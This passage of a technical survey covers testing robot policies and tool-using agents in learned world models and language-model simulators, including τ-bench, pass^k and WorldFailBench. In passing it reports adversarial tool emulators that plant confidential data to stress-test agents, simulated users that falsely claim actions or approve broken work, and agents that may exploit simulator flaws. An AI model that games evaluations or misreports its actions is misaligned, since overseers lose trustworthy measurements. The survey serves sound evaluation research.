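A sensible approach is to test the policy on many edited scenes in the model, then build a sample of those scenes by hand and test the real robot in them. The sample has to include scenes in which the model predicted success, because a tester who builds only the predicted failures can't find out how many failures the model missed. Suppose that the policy fails in 100 of 1,000 generated scenes, and the tester builds 20 of those and 20 of the others. If the real robot fails in 15 of the first 20 and 2 of the second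 20, the tester would estimate 75 real failures among the 100 predicted failures and 90 among the other 900 scenes. By these estimates, three quarters of the predicted failures are real, but the model missed more than half of all real failures.

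## Language models as simulated environments for tool-using agents

An agent that handles refunds or books flights works through text. It reads a customer's message, calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the reply and decides what to do next. Most of these agents are language models, and many have been trained further with reinforcement learning. A second language model can simulate the customer or the tools by writing their messages or replies. It then works as a world model, using the history and the agent's latest action to sample the next observation from a distribution. Because the observations are sampled, the same task gives a slightly different test each time.

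### Emulated tools, ordinary and hostile

Some tools are too risky to give to an untested agent, which might, for example, send money to the wrong person. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built ToolEmu to expose safety risks. It uses a language model to emulate the tools, so a mistake harms nobody. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *τ-bench* that the user in such tests gives a single instruction at the start that contains everything the agent needs.

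*SafeAgent* (2025) uses two emulators. The standard emulator receives the user's instruction, the history and the agent's latest action, and writes what the tool would ordinarily return. The adversarial emulator also receives a description of the risks in the task, and is prompted to return results that are dangerous but as realistic as possible. For instance, if the agent opens manuscript.txt, the adversarial emulator has to fill the file with something like confidential data.

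This method uses a written request to steer the simulation towards failures. It takes much less compute than optimising a video model's noise, but neither method estimates how likely a failure is. The task usually stays solvable. For example, an agent that finds confidential data in a file can still finish its job without passing the data on.

Emulated tests also raise false alarms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 31.2% for ToolEmu, which probably means that human reviewers rejected about three in ten of the failures it flagged. The same survey found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. Emulators may therefore also miss real failures, although the comparison is loose because the benchmarks use different tasks.

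### A simulated customer and a real database

τ-bench keeps the tools real and simulates only the customer. Yao and colleagues wrote the shop's and the airline's tools as ordinary Python functions that read and change a database. A language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer from a written instruction that the agent never sees. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

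When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent told the simulated customer what she needed to know. The customer's wording can vary without changing the right answer. Because the tools are code, their replies aren't made up, so any simulation errors come from the customer.

To check that each task had only one correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined the tasks it rarely or never completed. Even then, typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions caused four of the 40 GPT-4o agent failures they reviewed.

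### Succeeding every time

A company with thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k repeated trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If a task has n trials and c of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right],$$

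which is the share of all possible selections of k trials that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials, pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task and the trials are independent, pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Real results are usually higher, because some tasks are easier than others. The average success rate is 80% in every row of this table:

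| Success rates of the tasks | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| Every task 80% | 0.17 |
| Half the tasks 100%, half 60% | 0.51 |
| Four fifths 100%, one fifth 0% | 0.80 |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. A high value can therefore come from an agent that is predictable but not good, because it always fails the same tasks.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single trials on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of the same task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, says in its progress report *τ-knowledge* that frontier models now routinely exceed 80% in a single trial on the older tasks. Sierra has added a harder banking test in which the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right procedure. *E-Bench*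 (2026), which tests multi-step tool use, also reports results from repeated trials.

| Agent and test | One trial | All k trials | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61.2% | under 25% (k = 8) | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-Banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-Banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2% |
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench | 73.8% | 58.8% (k = 3) | 40% |

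GPT-5.5's score is the best that Sierra reports for the banking test, though newer models may have scored higher. The two banking rows aren't strictly comparable, because Sierra standardised the search tools and raised the reasoning effort between them. Still, consistency seems to have improved along with the average. After one success on a banking task, GPT-5.2 had a 36% chance of also succeeding in three further trials, and GPT-5.5 had a 55% chance.

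Repeated trials also help show whether a task is solvable. Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of E-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% in all three. It therefore both succeeded and failed on about 29% of the tasks, and its successes showed that those tasks could be solved without the need for a separate reference agent.

Pass^k measures consistency under normal conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that τ-bench adds no perturbations or faults. In the original τ-bench experiments, the agent's temperature was 0 and the simulated customer's was 1, so most of the variation came from the customer's wording, and no one tested the agent with that variation increased.

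The voice version in Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release comes closer to a stress test. The simulated customer has an accent and calls from a noisy café on a bad phone line, and adjustable settings control how patient the caller is and how readily they interrupt. Three commercial voice agents scored between 31% and 51% with clean audio and between 26% and 38% under realistic conditions. One common problem was that the agent misheard a name or e-mail address and then couldn't identify the customer. Because the benchmark applies noise and interruptions together, the headline scores don't show how much each contributes.

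### Simulated customers and real people

All these scores depend on the simulated customer behaving like a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of the 495 conversations with people, with a standard error of only about two percentage points. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

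The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o used three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier took eight turns: they gave a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried again and then couldn't identify the order. The simulated customer supplied everything in full sentences and finished in three turns.

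Asking the model to play a more difficult customer didn't solve the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, about twice as often as people did on the same tasks. The gap between the agent's success with simulated and human customers also widened. The trial tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

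τ-bench's scoring is open to dispute. The people who played the customers considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. Some of these may be correct solutions that τ-bench scored wrongly, but others may be real mistakes that the customers missed because they couldn't see whether the agent changed the right record in the database.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates with simulated customers can be too low or too high. They sorted retail tasks by how many times out of five a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a GPT-4o customer, and chose three tasks from each of the six levels. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had never solved in simulation, but only 39.0% at those it had solved three times out of five. Averaged over the levels,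 the success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with people. These averages are close because the errors partly cancel out, while the average gap within a level was 15.1 points.

The way the tasks were chosen may partly explain the surprising result at the hardest level. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance and would have done better in a rerun with the same simulated customer. This doesn't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although three tasks per level is a very small sample.

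The result most relevant to brittleness is that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 participants. The requests were the same and people in both groups could get them fulfilled, so the agent is sensitive to something about how customers write. Testing with a simulated customer who always writes polite, complete sentences would not have revealed this, even if the conversation were repeated eight times.

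### When the customer makes the mistake

Changing the language model that plays the customer can change an agent's score as much as replacing human customers with simulated ones. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% across four customer models. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven customer models with GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 newer τ-bench tasks. The average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and the score on retail tasks ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. A tester comparing two agents from different publications could easily mistake an effect this large for a difference between the agents.

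Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions, and found that in 24.4% of the successful conversations they hadn't. Most often, the customers gave information before the agent asked for it. This hardly affected the success rate, but it saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation, so the agent passed without doing part of the job. In another case, a customer with a faulty phone said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

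Less often, the customer abandoned its goal or accepted a result that it should have refused. The agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower in those conversations. Difficult tasks may cause both the customer and the agent to fail, so the customer's errors may not explain the whole difference. But a benchmark that scores only the agent will count these conversations against it, just as a robot's score suffers when a video model makes an object vanish. GPT-5.4-mini was the customer that followed its instructions least reliably, and the agent's average score was lowest with it. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per customer and had one language model both write and apply most of the criteria, so the exact shares are provisional.

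Giving the customer its own tools removes some of these errors. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a telecom test in which the customer operates a simulated phone, and the phone's actual state determines what the customer can do and observe. The customer can still make false claims, as the airplane-mode mistake in that test shows, but the test leaves a record that exposes them.

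Automatic checks on simulated users also miss some faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as stopping early, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected five or six of them. None detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking, and their combined scores were higher for users that had been told to approve broken work. The paper's new measures detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the measures.

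*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses 483 episodes with real people to compare simulated and human conversations in pairs. It checks whether both conversations in a pair have the same outcome and, when both fail, whether the agent, the user or the environment was at fault. This is stricter than comparing average success rates, because it would catch an agent that fails equally often in simulation but for different reasons.

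### Models trained to play the environment

General-purpose language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which may be why they are so cooperative when they simulate customers. Engineers have therefore trained models specifically to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four of these models, one of which sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent being tested did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor understanding of complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

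Training language models to simulate environments works better for simple text worlds than for software tools. *From Word to World* (2025) fine-tuned open language models on recorded transitions, and they predicted the next state with 99% accuracy in ALFWorld and 98% in SciWorld, both text worlds. On replies from a large collection of software tools, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 49%. Tool replies are probably harder to predict because they depend on data the model doesn't have, such as somebody's calendar.

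The same study measures agents' success rates in the real environment, in the simulated one, and when the actions chosen in simulation are carried out in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the third rate divided by the first. If an agent succeeds in 60% of tasks in the real environment and its simulated actions work there in 54%, the ratio is 0.9. This tests the simulator by its effect on agents, but it gives little information about harsher conditions unless the tester repeats the measurement under them.

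Many comparisons of emulated and real tools examine only the tools' replies. *MCP-Persona* (2026) replayed 50 recorded interactions with Lark, a workplace app, in simulated versions of its tools. A simulator built from the documentation alone returned generic error messages, whereas one built from the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the server's specific error codes much better. An agent can often recover from an error if it knows the cause, so generic messages could make it look worse at recovering than it is. However, the study measured only how similar the replies were, not the effect on an agent's success rate.

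Emulators can also be too strict. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks language models against environments that run as code, where the correct result of every action is known. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), the errors *EnvSimBench* examines include a simulator inventing a rule and blocking an action that the real environment would accept. Giving up after such a refusal doesn't show that an agent is brittle.

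Researchers built most of these trained simulators to train agents. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents with simulated tools, mentions a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that imitates more than 20,000 tools, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to simulate environments for general-purpose agents. A tester could use such a model to test a frozen agent on thousands of unfamiliar tools. But an agent trained in the same simulator may have learned habits that work only there, such as relying on customers to volunteer their order numbers.

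## Whether failures in the model are failures in the world

The results of testing a robot in a learned world model depend on the model as well as the robot. If the robot drops a cup in a generated video, the cause may be an error in the model rather than a weakness in the robot. Model errors may also hide real weaknesses, so a thousand videos without a drop don't prove that the robot is robust. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often robot world models produce misleading results, and whether those results make the robot look more or less robust than it is.

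### From a simulated failure to a brittle agent

The argument from a simulated failure to brittleness has four premises, and each can be false.

1. *The agent failed in the model.* The scorer may have made a mistake. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used GPT-4o to judge their videos. When they checked it on recordings of a real robot, it marked 19% of the successful attempts as failures.
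2. *The model predicted the decisive steps correctly.* In one of the videos that Quevedo and colleagues' model generated, an orange simply disappears.
3. *The agent would meet such a situation.* A robot may fail at a table tilted by 30 degrees, but few kitchens have one. An earlier error in the model may also have led the agent into a position it would never reach in reality.
4. *The task was still solvable.* The changed scene may put the cup where no robot arm of that length can reach it.

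If all four premises are true and the agent does well under normal conditions, the agent is brittle. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

The second premise can hold even if the generated video has visual errors, such as flickering wallpaper, as long as the real environment would have responded to the agent's actions as the model did at the steps where the failure occurred.

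### From no simulated failure to a robust agent

The opposite argument also has four premises: the tests covered the conditions the agent will face, the tester ran enough rollouts to see a rare failure, the agent would also have failed in the model wherever it would fail in the world, and the scorer would have recognised the failure.

The third premise is false if the model tends to predict success for actions that in fact fail, which researchers call *optimism*, or if the agent has learned to exploit the model's errors. A tester can replay a simulated failure and look for the cause, but has nothing to replay when the simulation misses a failure.

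| Source of the error | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Marks a success as a failure | Marks a failure as a success |
| Model's prediction | The cup vanishes from a closed gripper | The cup stays in an open gripper |
| Choice of conditions | The scene never occurs in practice | The tester left out a scene that does occur |
| Difficulty of the task | The model makes the task impossible | The model makes the task too easy |

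### Why predicted success can be too low or too high

The world model in the Veo study underestimated success, while Ma and colleagues found that many models overestimated it. A short calculation shows how the same model can do both.

Let s be the agent's real success rate, f the share of real successes that the model turns into failures, and o the share of real failures that it turns into successes. The predicted success rate is then

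$$\hat s = s(1-f) + (1-s)\,o = o + (1-f-o)\,s.$$

Suppose the model turns 30% of real successes into failures (f) and 30% of real failures into successes (o). An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time then succeeds 66% of the time in the model, and an agent that really succeeds 10% of the time succeeds 34% of the time. The model's estimate is too low for the good agent, which has many successes to lose, and too high for the bad one. The errors cancel out when the real success rate s equals o / (o + f), which is 50% here.

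According to the formula, the model multiplies every real difference between agents by 1 − f − o, so a ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong. Here the good agent still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 80 percentage points to 32. If f and o add up to 1, the model predicts the same score for every agent, and if they add up to more than 1, the ranking is reversed.

Different causes raise f and o. Poorly simulated contact raises f by turning successes into failures, and these errors have more time to occur in longer tasks. Training mostly on successful recordings probably raises o. Scoring errors add to both.

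Quevedo and colleagues' results show both kinds of bias in one world model, an early version of WorldGym. They tested OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, in LIBERO, a hand-written simulator of robot-arm tasks. They had trained the world model on some of OpenVLA's rollouts, so its training data included examples of how this policy moves. They then added random noise to the policy to make its actions less like those in the training data.

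| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the model's estimated success rates were too low for the familiar policy and too high for the three noisy ones, but still ranked the noisy ones correctly. That ranking is weak evidence, because the real success rates at the two lower noise levels have standard errors of 5 and 6 points, which makes them hard to tell apart.

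With the first row, which averages the results they report for each group of tasks, each column can be read from top to bottom as a robustness curve. In LIBERO, the mildest noise reduces success from 67% to 9%, while in the world model success goes from 42% to 50%. The rise is well within the margin of error, but a tester who relied on the model would have wrongly concluded that mild noise does not harm this policy.

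Constant values of f and o can't produce this result unless they add up to at least 1. More likely, o rose when the actions became unfamiliar. At the mildest noise level, the model must have turned at least 45% of the real failures into successes, because the real successes can account for only 9 of the 50 points.

### Optimism under actions that should fail

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured optimism directly. They took successful robot recordings, kept the starting image, and changed the actions so that the attempt should fail, for example by opening the gripper too early, weakening the grip or moving the arm past the object. They then checked whether the world model still predicted success. For models that take written instructions instead of motor commands, they described the same mistakes in words.

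The 12 versions of robot and general video models predicted success for between 13% and 87% of these mistakes, depending on the version. Larger models weren't reliably better. A version of the robot model DreamDojo with 2 billion parameters predicted failure in 48.7% of the cases, while one with 14 billion did so in only 12.8%.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the training data cause the problem. Robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a model can predict most videos well by generating a successful outcome from the first frame. Their results fit this explanation. Further training on successful recordings raised the smaller DreamDojo's score for completing ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but the share of mistakes for which it predicted failure fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Tests on ordinary tasks alone would have shown a large improvement and missed this decline.

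The individual scores are rough, since most are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. Wan 2.1, a general video model, scored highest at 87%, but its videos did badly on quality and plausibility in a small pilot study. Some of its predicted failures may therefore be videos too poor for anyone to have recognised a success.

MiraBench's labels are also a problem, because they are based on the assumption that each changed sequence of actions would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, used the same types of mistakes in LIBERO but ran every changed sequence in the simulator. In their main test set, 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still succeeded. They deliberately included mild mistakes, so this share doesn't carry over to MiraBench. But if some of MiraBench's changed actions would also have worked, the benchmark has counted correct predictions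 of success as optimism.

### Failing for the same reason and at the same step

A model may predict the right success rate but the wrong failures. Suppose that in the real world, a robot drops a cloth on the way to the basket, but in the model it reaches for the basket instead of the cloth. Both attempts fail, so the success rates match, but engineers relying on the model would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the problem is its grip.

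Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven world models for errors of this kind. The benchmark has three parts:

- *Failure reason*: does the agent fail equally often through bad planning, such as choosing the wrong object, and through bad execution, such as losing its grip?
- *Failure stage*: does it fail at the same step of the task, for instance while grasping or while placing?
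- *Failure boundary*: does its success rate collapse under the same changes to the scene?

The largest part of the study uses RoboTwin, a hand-written simulator of two-armed robots. Five frozen policies each attempted 20 tasks 50 times, giving 5,000 reference rollouts. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same policies in closed loop inside each world model, from the same starting images. They had fine-tuned every model on the same expert recordings. Two language models judged whether each attempt in the generated videos succeeded, and an expert settled disagreements. Human experts labelled why and at what stage each failure occurred.

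Two sets of rollouts would differ by chance even if the world model were perfect. To measure this variation, Zhang and colleagues ran all the policies in RoboTwin a second time from the same scenes and compared the two sets of real results. This *repeat-run baseline* shows how much agreement a perfect simulator could achieve.

The table shows the results for DW05, the model that best tracked success rates, alongside the range for all seven models. The correlations are calculated across the five policies within each task, then averaged over tasks.

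| Measure | DW05 | All seven models | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.597 | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of planning failures | 0.456 | −0.121 to 0.456 | 0.796 |
| Correlation of execution failures | 0.348 | −0.306 to 0.348 | 0.831 |
| Correlation of failures at each stage | 0.052 | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 15.9 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |

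DW05 gives a fair idea of which policies succeed more often, but almost no idea of where they fail. Correlations from only five policies are unreliable, but the small number of policies can't be the main reason the correlation is only 0.052, because the baseline repeat runs also compare five policies at a time and reach 0.903.

One task was to arrange three blocks by size. A policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of real episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%. All five policies showed the same shift from grasping failures to placing failures. A team relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks, even though most real attempts failed at the first grasp.

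Zhang and colleagues also checked whether they had stopped the simulated rollouts too early. They extended 3,500 failed rollouts to the simulator's full time limit, and only 17 went on to succeed.

### The bottle at −80 degrees

The third part of the benchmark is the closest to a stress test. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They then selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin whose real success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

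Pairs chosen for their large differences are more likely to be ones where luck exaggerated the difference. To avoid this bias, the researchers fixed the list of pairs and then measured the real success rates again with ten new runs per condition. They also ran each world model ten times per condition.

In one pair, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 has to pick up and adjust a bottle. It succeeded in all ten real runs with the bottle rotated to −60° and failed in all ten at −80°. Four of the seven world models predicted that the success rate would rise, and one predicted no change. The other two, A2World and GE-Sim, predicted a fall of only 20 points. The real drop is sharp for a 20-degree change, but to call the policy brittle we would also need to know that some other policy can handle the bottle at −80°.

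The next table shows how often the models correctly predicted which of the two conditions was harder. A prediction of no change counts as wrong.

| What changed | Best model | All seven models | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 49.1% to 68.5% | 100% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 25.6% to 59.0% | 95% |
| Size | 75.8% | 28.8% to 75.8% | 100% |

No model scored highest on every kind of change. Ctrl-World had the highest score for size but only 35.9% for orientation, while GE-Sim had the highest score for orientation and 42.4% for size. A model that passes a check on one kind of change may therefore fail on another.

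In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the models understated how much the change affected the policy. This is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The comparisons aren't independent, because they come from seven models tested on the same 60 pairs. Repeat runs also differed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average. With ten runs per condition, differences that small are plausible only if the policies almost always succeeded in one condition of a pair and almost always failed in the other. Most of the real changes must then have been close to 100 points, the largest change possible, so the models had little room to overstate them.

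The models also ran only in the two conditions of each pair. If a model showed the bottle policy collapsing between −80° and −100° instead, its robustness curve would be as steep as the real one but in the wrong place, and the benchmark would count this as an understated change. A misplaced drop is still a serious error, but a tester could correct for it by leaving a safety margin. The cases where a model predicted that the harder condition was easier are more troubling, because a safety margin can't correct for them.

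In LIBERO, the errors went the other way. When a book was turned from 40° to 50°, a policy's real success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both angles. Across all the LIBERO pairs, no model got the direction right more than 17.5% of the time for any kind of change, compared with at least 85% for the repeat runs. A model in which the agent fails everywhere can't show where the agent's problems begin, however cautious the model may seem.

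Zhang and colleagues also tested six of the models on two tasks with a real humanoid robot. A2World reproduced the differences between policies moderately well for sweeping up rubbish (a correlation of 0.47 for failure stages) but hardly at all for collecting clothes (0.05). They didn't repeat any runs on the real robot, so we don't know how much agreement was possible. Throughout the study, each model had only one camera view, and some may do better with several.

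### Adding failures to the training data

If optimism comes from training on successes, training on failures should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this with a method called CureWM and looked at which failures help most.

They start from a simple observation. Suppose the training data contain only one action for each situation x, so that the action is always a = π(x). For any model f(x, a), we can then define

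$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

which ignores the action but makes exactly the same predictions on every training example. The data therefore give the model no need to learn what a different action would have done. A real network may learn it anyway from similar situations, but nothing in the data forces it to.

CureWM supplies the missing comparisons by altering successful demonstrations. It keeps the first part of each demonstration unchanged, then introduces a mistake, such as a slip or a tilted wrist, at several levels of severity. The simulator or the real robot carries out the changed actions, and the result determines the label. Xu and colleagues then fine-tune the existing model on the original data, the failures, and the attempts that succeeded despite the mistake.

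Their main experiment uses Cosmos Policy, a robot model that outputs a value between 0 and 1 along with its predictions. The value should be high if the attempt will succeed, and they treated anything above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They compared CureWM with the same model trained for just as long on the official data alone. The first two rows below are their results for one group of LIBERO tasks, and the last two apply those rates to the 484 failures and 1,196 successes in the test set.

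| | Official data only | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures predicted as successes | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Real successes predicted as failures | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Predicted failures that were real | 21% | 43% |
| Predicted successes that were really failures | 32% | 16% |

Across the test set, 29% of attempts failed. Before the repair, an attempt that the model predicted would fail was therefore less likely to fail than one picked at random, and f and o in the earlier formula added up to slightly more than 1. After the repair, they added up to about 0.68, and a predicted failure became evidence of an actual one. Most predicted failures still did not happen, partly because false alarms had risen.

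Repeating the training gave weaker results. Across four repaired models, optimism averaged 38% and ranged from 30% to 43%. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations not in the official training data, so the test provides little evidence about entirely new situations.

Low optimism alone is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because a model that predicts failure for nearly every attempt will also have low optimism. In a group of longer tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successes. Xu and colleagues deliberately produced a milder form of this by labelling all the changed attempts as failures, including those that had succeeded. The resulting model predicted failure more often for successes and failures alike, and was worse than CureWM at telling them apart.

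The kind of failure used for training also mattered. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one model on 140 failures from ordinary runs of a policy and another on 140 failures made by changing successful demonstrations. The first model predicted success for 67% of the test failures and the second for 47%. More importantly, the average value for successful attempts exceeded that for failed ones by only 0.014 in the first model and by 0.124 in the second. The second model had an advantage because the test failures were made in the same way as its training data.

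Xu and colleagues used a real robot arm that moved a cup, and compared the model's predicted images with recordings of a success and a failure. They tested 30 sequences of actions that fail. When the model had been trained only on successful demonstrations, its prediction looked more like the success in 27 cases, and after the repair this fell to 10. Three people who didn't know which model had produced which video judged the predictions for 15 of these sequences. They considered none of the repaired model's predictions successful, compared with 8 from a model that had only been adapted to the scene. But repairing the model with the cup didn't clearly help with cubes, and the researchers did not test whether a repaired model ranks policies better.

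### Searching for the world model's own failures

A tester can search for weaknesses in the world model as well as in the agent. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BasinLens, a method that looks for ordinary starting conditions in which the world model's predictions are badly wrong.

The main example is LeWM's world model in Push-T, a block-pushing task. Each starting condition sets positions for the agent, the block and the goal that the simulator accepts as normal. BasinLens chooses a condition, runs both the simulator and the world model from it, and measures how far apart they end up. Because the result varies with the random seed, BasinLens uses eight seeds and averages the four largest errors (the CVaR over the worst half).

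To choose the next condition, BasinLens fits a statistical model to the errors found so far and looks for regions where errors are likely to be large or are still uncertain. It also takes the worst conditions found so far and changes one feature at a time, such as the agent's starting position.

Each search could test 64 of 12,016 possible conditions. BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of its searches, the statistical model alone in 40.6%, and random choice in 10.9%. BasinLens clearly did better than random choice, but its advantage over the statistical model alone could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

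Picking the worst of many noisy measurements exaggerates how bad it is, so Shi and colleagues used new seeds to retest the conditions they had found. The average error was 1.311, slightly higher than the 1.186 for the simulator's default starting condition. A second check, on a different set of conditions, gave a clearer result. Conditions one small step away from the worst ones found had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.546 for those around randomly chosen conditions. At least in Push-T, the model's large errors therefore cluster, so a tester who finds one can expect more nearby.

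A world model can be inaccurate even in regions that look ordinary. In a navigation task with two rooms, changing only the agent's starting position, to another valid one, raised the average error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. If an agent fails in such a region, the failure is weak evidence of a flaw in the agent.

The method needs a reference environment for every measurement, which is easy to provide for Push-T but hard for a real kitchen. A large prediction error doesn't always change whether the agent succeeds. Simpler searches sometimes work as well or better. In the Atari studies, random choice or the statistical model alone did best. Shi and colleagues stress that a valid condition need not be common, so the search doesn't estimate how often the model will be wrong in use.

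### The case for trusting the rankings

Researchers who use world models to evaluate policies can reply that they often need only a ranking. The rankings in the Veo study held despite the low scores, and they can hold in any model whose false alarms and missed failures are similar for all the policies.

They can also reply that the models are improving. Ma and colleagues ran more than 324,000 evaluation rollouts with seven world models to find which design choices make a model a reliable evaluator. Their model, GigaWorld-1, beat strong competitors by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement with real results. WorldFailBench didn't include GigaWorld-1, so the benchmark's results don't show how well it reproduces why and at what stage failures occur. CureWM's results suggest that at least part of the optimism comes from the choice of training data, which engineers can change.

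How convincing a high correlation is depends on what the researchers compared. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs three policies on WorldGym's 17 real-robot tasks in five world models. It reports correlations across the tasks for each policy, and also for all 51 combinations of policy and task together. A pooled correlation can be high simply because the model knows which tasks are hard, as in this invented example:

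| | Policy A, real | Policy A, predicted | Policy B, real | Policy B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Medium task | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Hard task | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The correlation over all six pairs is 0.95, yet the model picks the wrong policy in every task. WorldFailBench avoids this effect by comparing policies within one task at a time, which may be one reason its correlations are much lower than those in other studies.

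Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A stress test can be wrong even for a familiar policy, because it compares the policy's results under normal and harder conditions. A model that ranks ten policies correctly at a tidy table can still get this comparison wrong if it misses more failures at a cluttered one.

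## From simulated scores to a claim about an agent

How much a world model's errors matter depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If a robot drops the cup in 12 of 200 simulated rollouts, the tester might want to make any of four claims:

- *Existence*: there is a situation in which this agent fails although the task is solvable.
- *Comparison*: this agent is more robust than another one.
- *Severity*: the agent's performance falls by a certain amount as conditions get harder.
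- *Frequency*: the agent will fail in a certain share of cases in use.

### What each claim needs

The claim that an agent can fail at a task needs the least evidence. One simulated failure is enough if the agent also fails from the same starting state in the reference environment and a person or another agent can do the task there. It doesn't matter how the tester found the case.

Comparing two agents takes many more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Starting both agents from the same situations can reduce this number. McNemar's test then uses only the starts where one agent succeeds and the other fails. If there are 20 such starts out of 100, and agent A succeeds in 15 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The survey also describes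 a test that saves up to 32% of trials by letting engineers stop once the answer is clear.

Those numbers are for comparing success rates under one set of conditions. Robustness concerns the drop in success rate between two sets of conditions, and estimates of a drop are noisier. Suppose agent A falls from 90% to 70% and agent B from 80% to 70%, with each rate estimated from 100 independent trials. B's drop is ten points smaller, but the standard error of that difference is about eight points.

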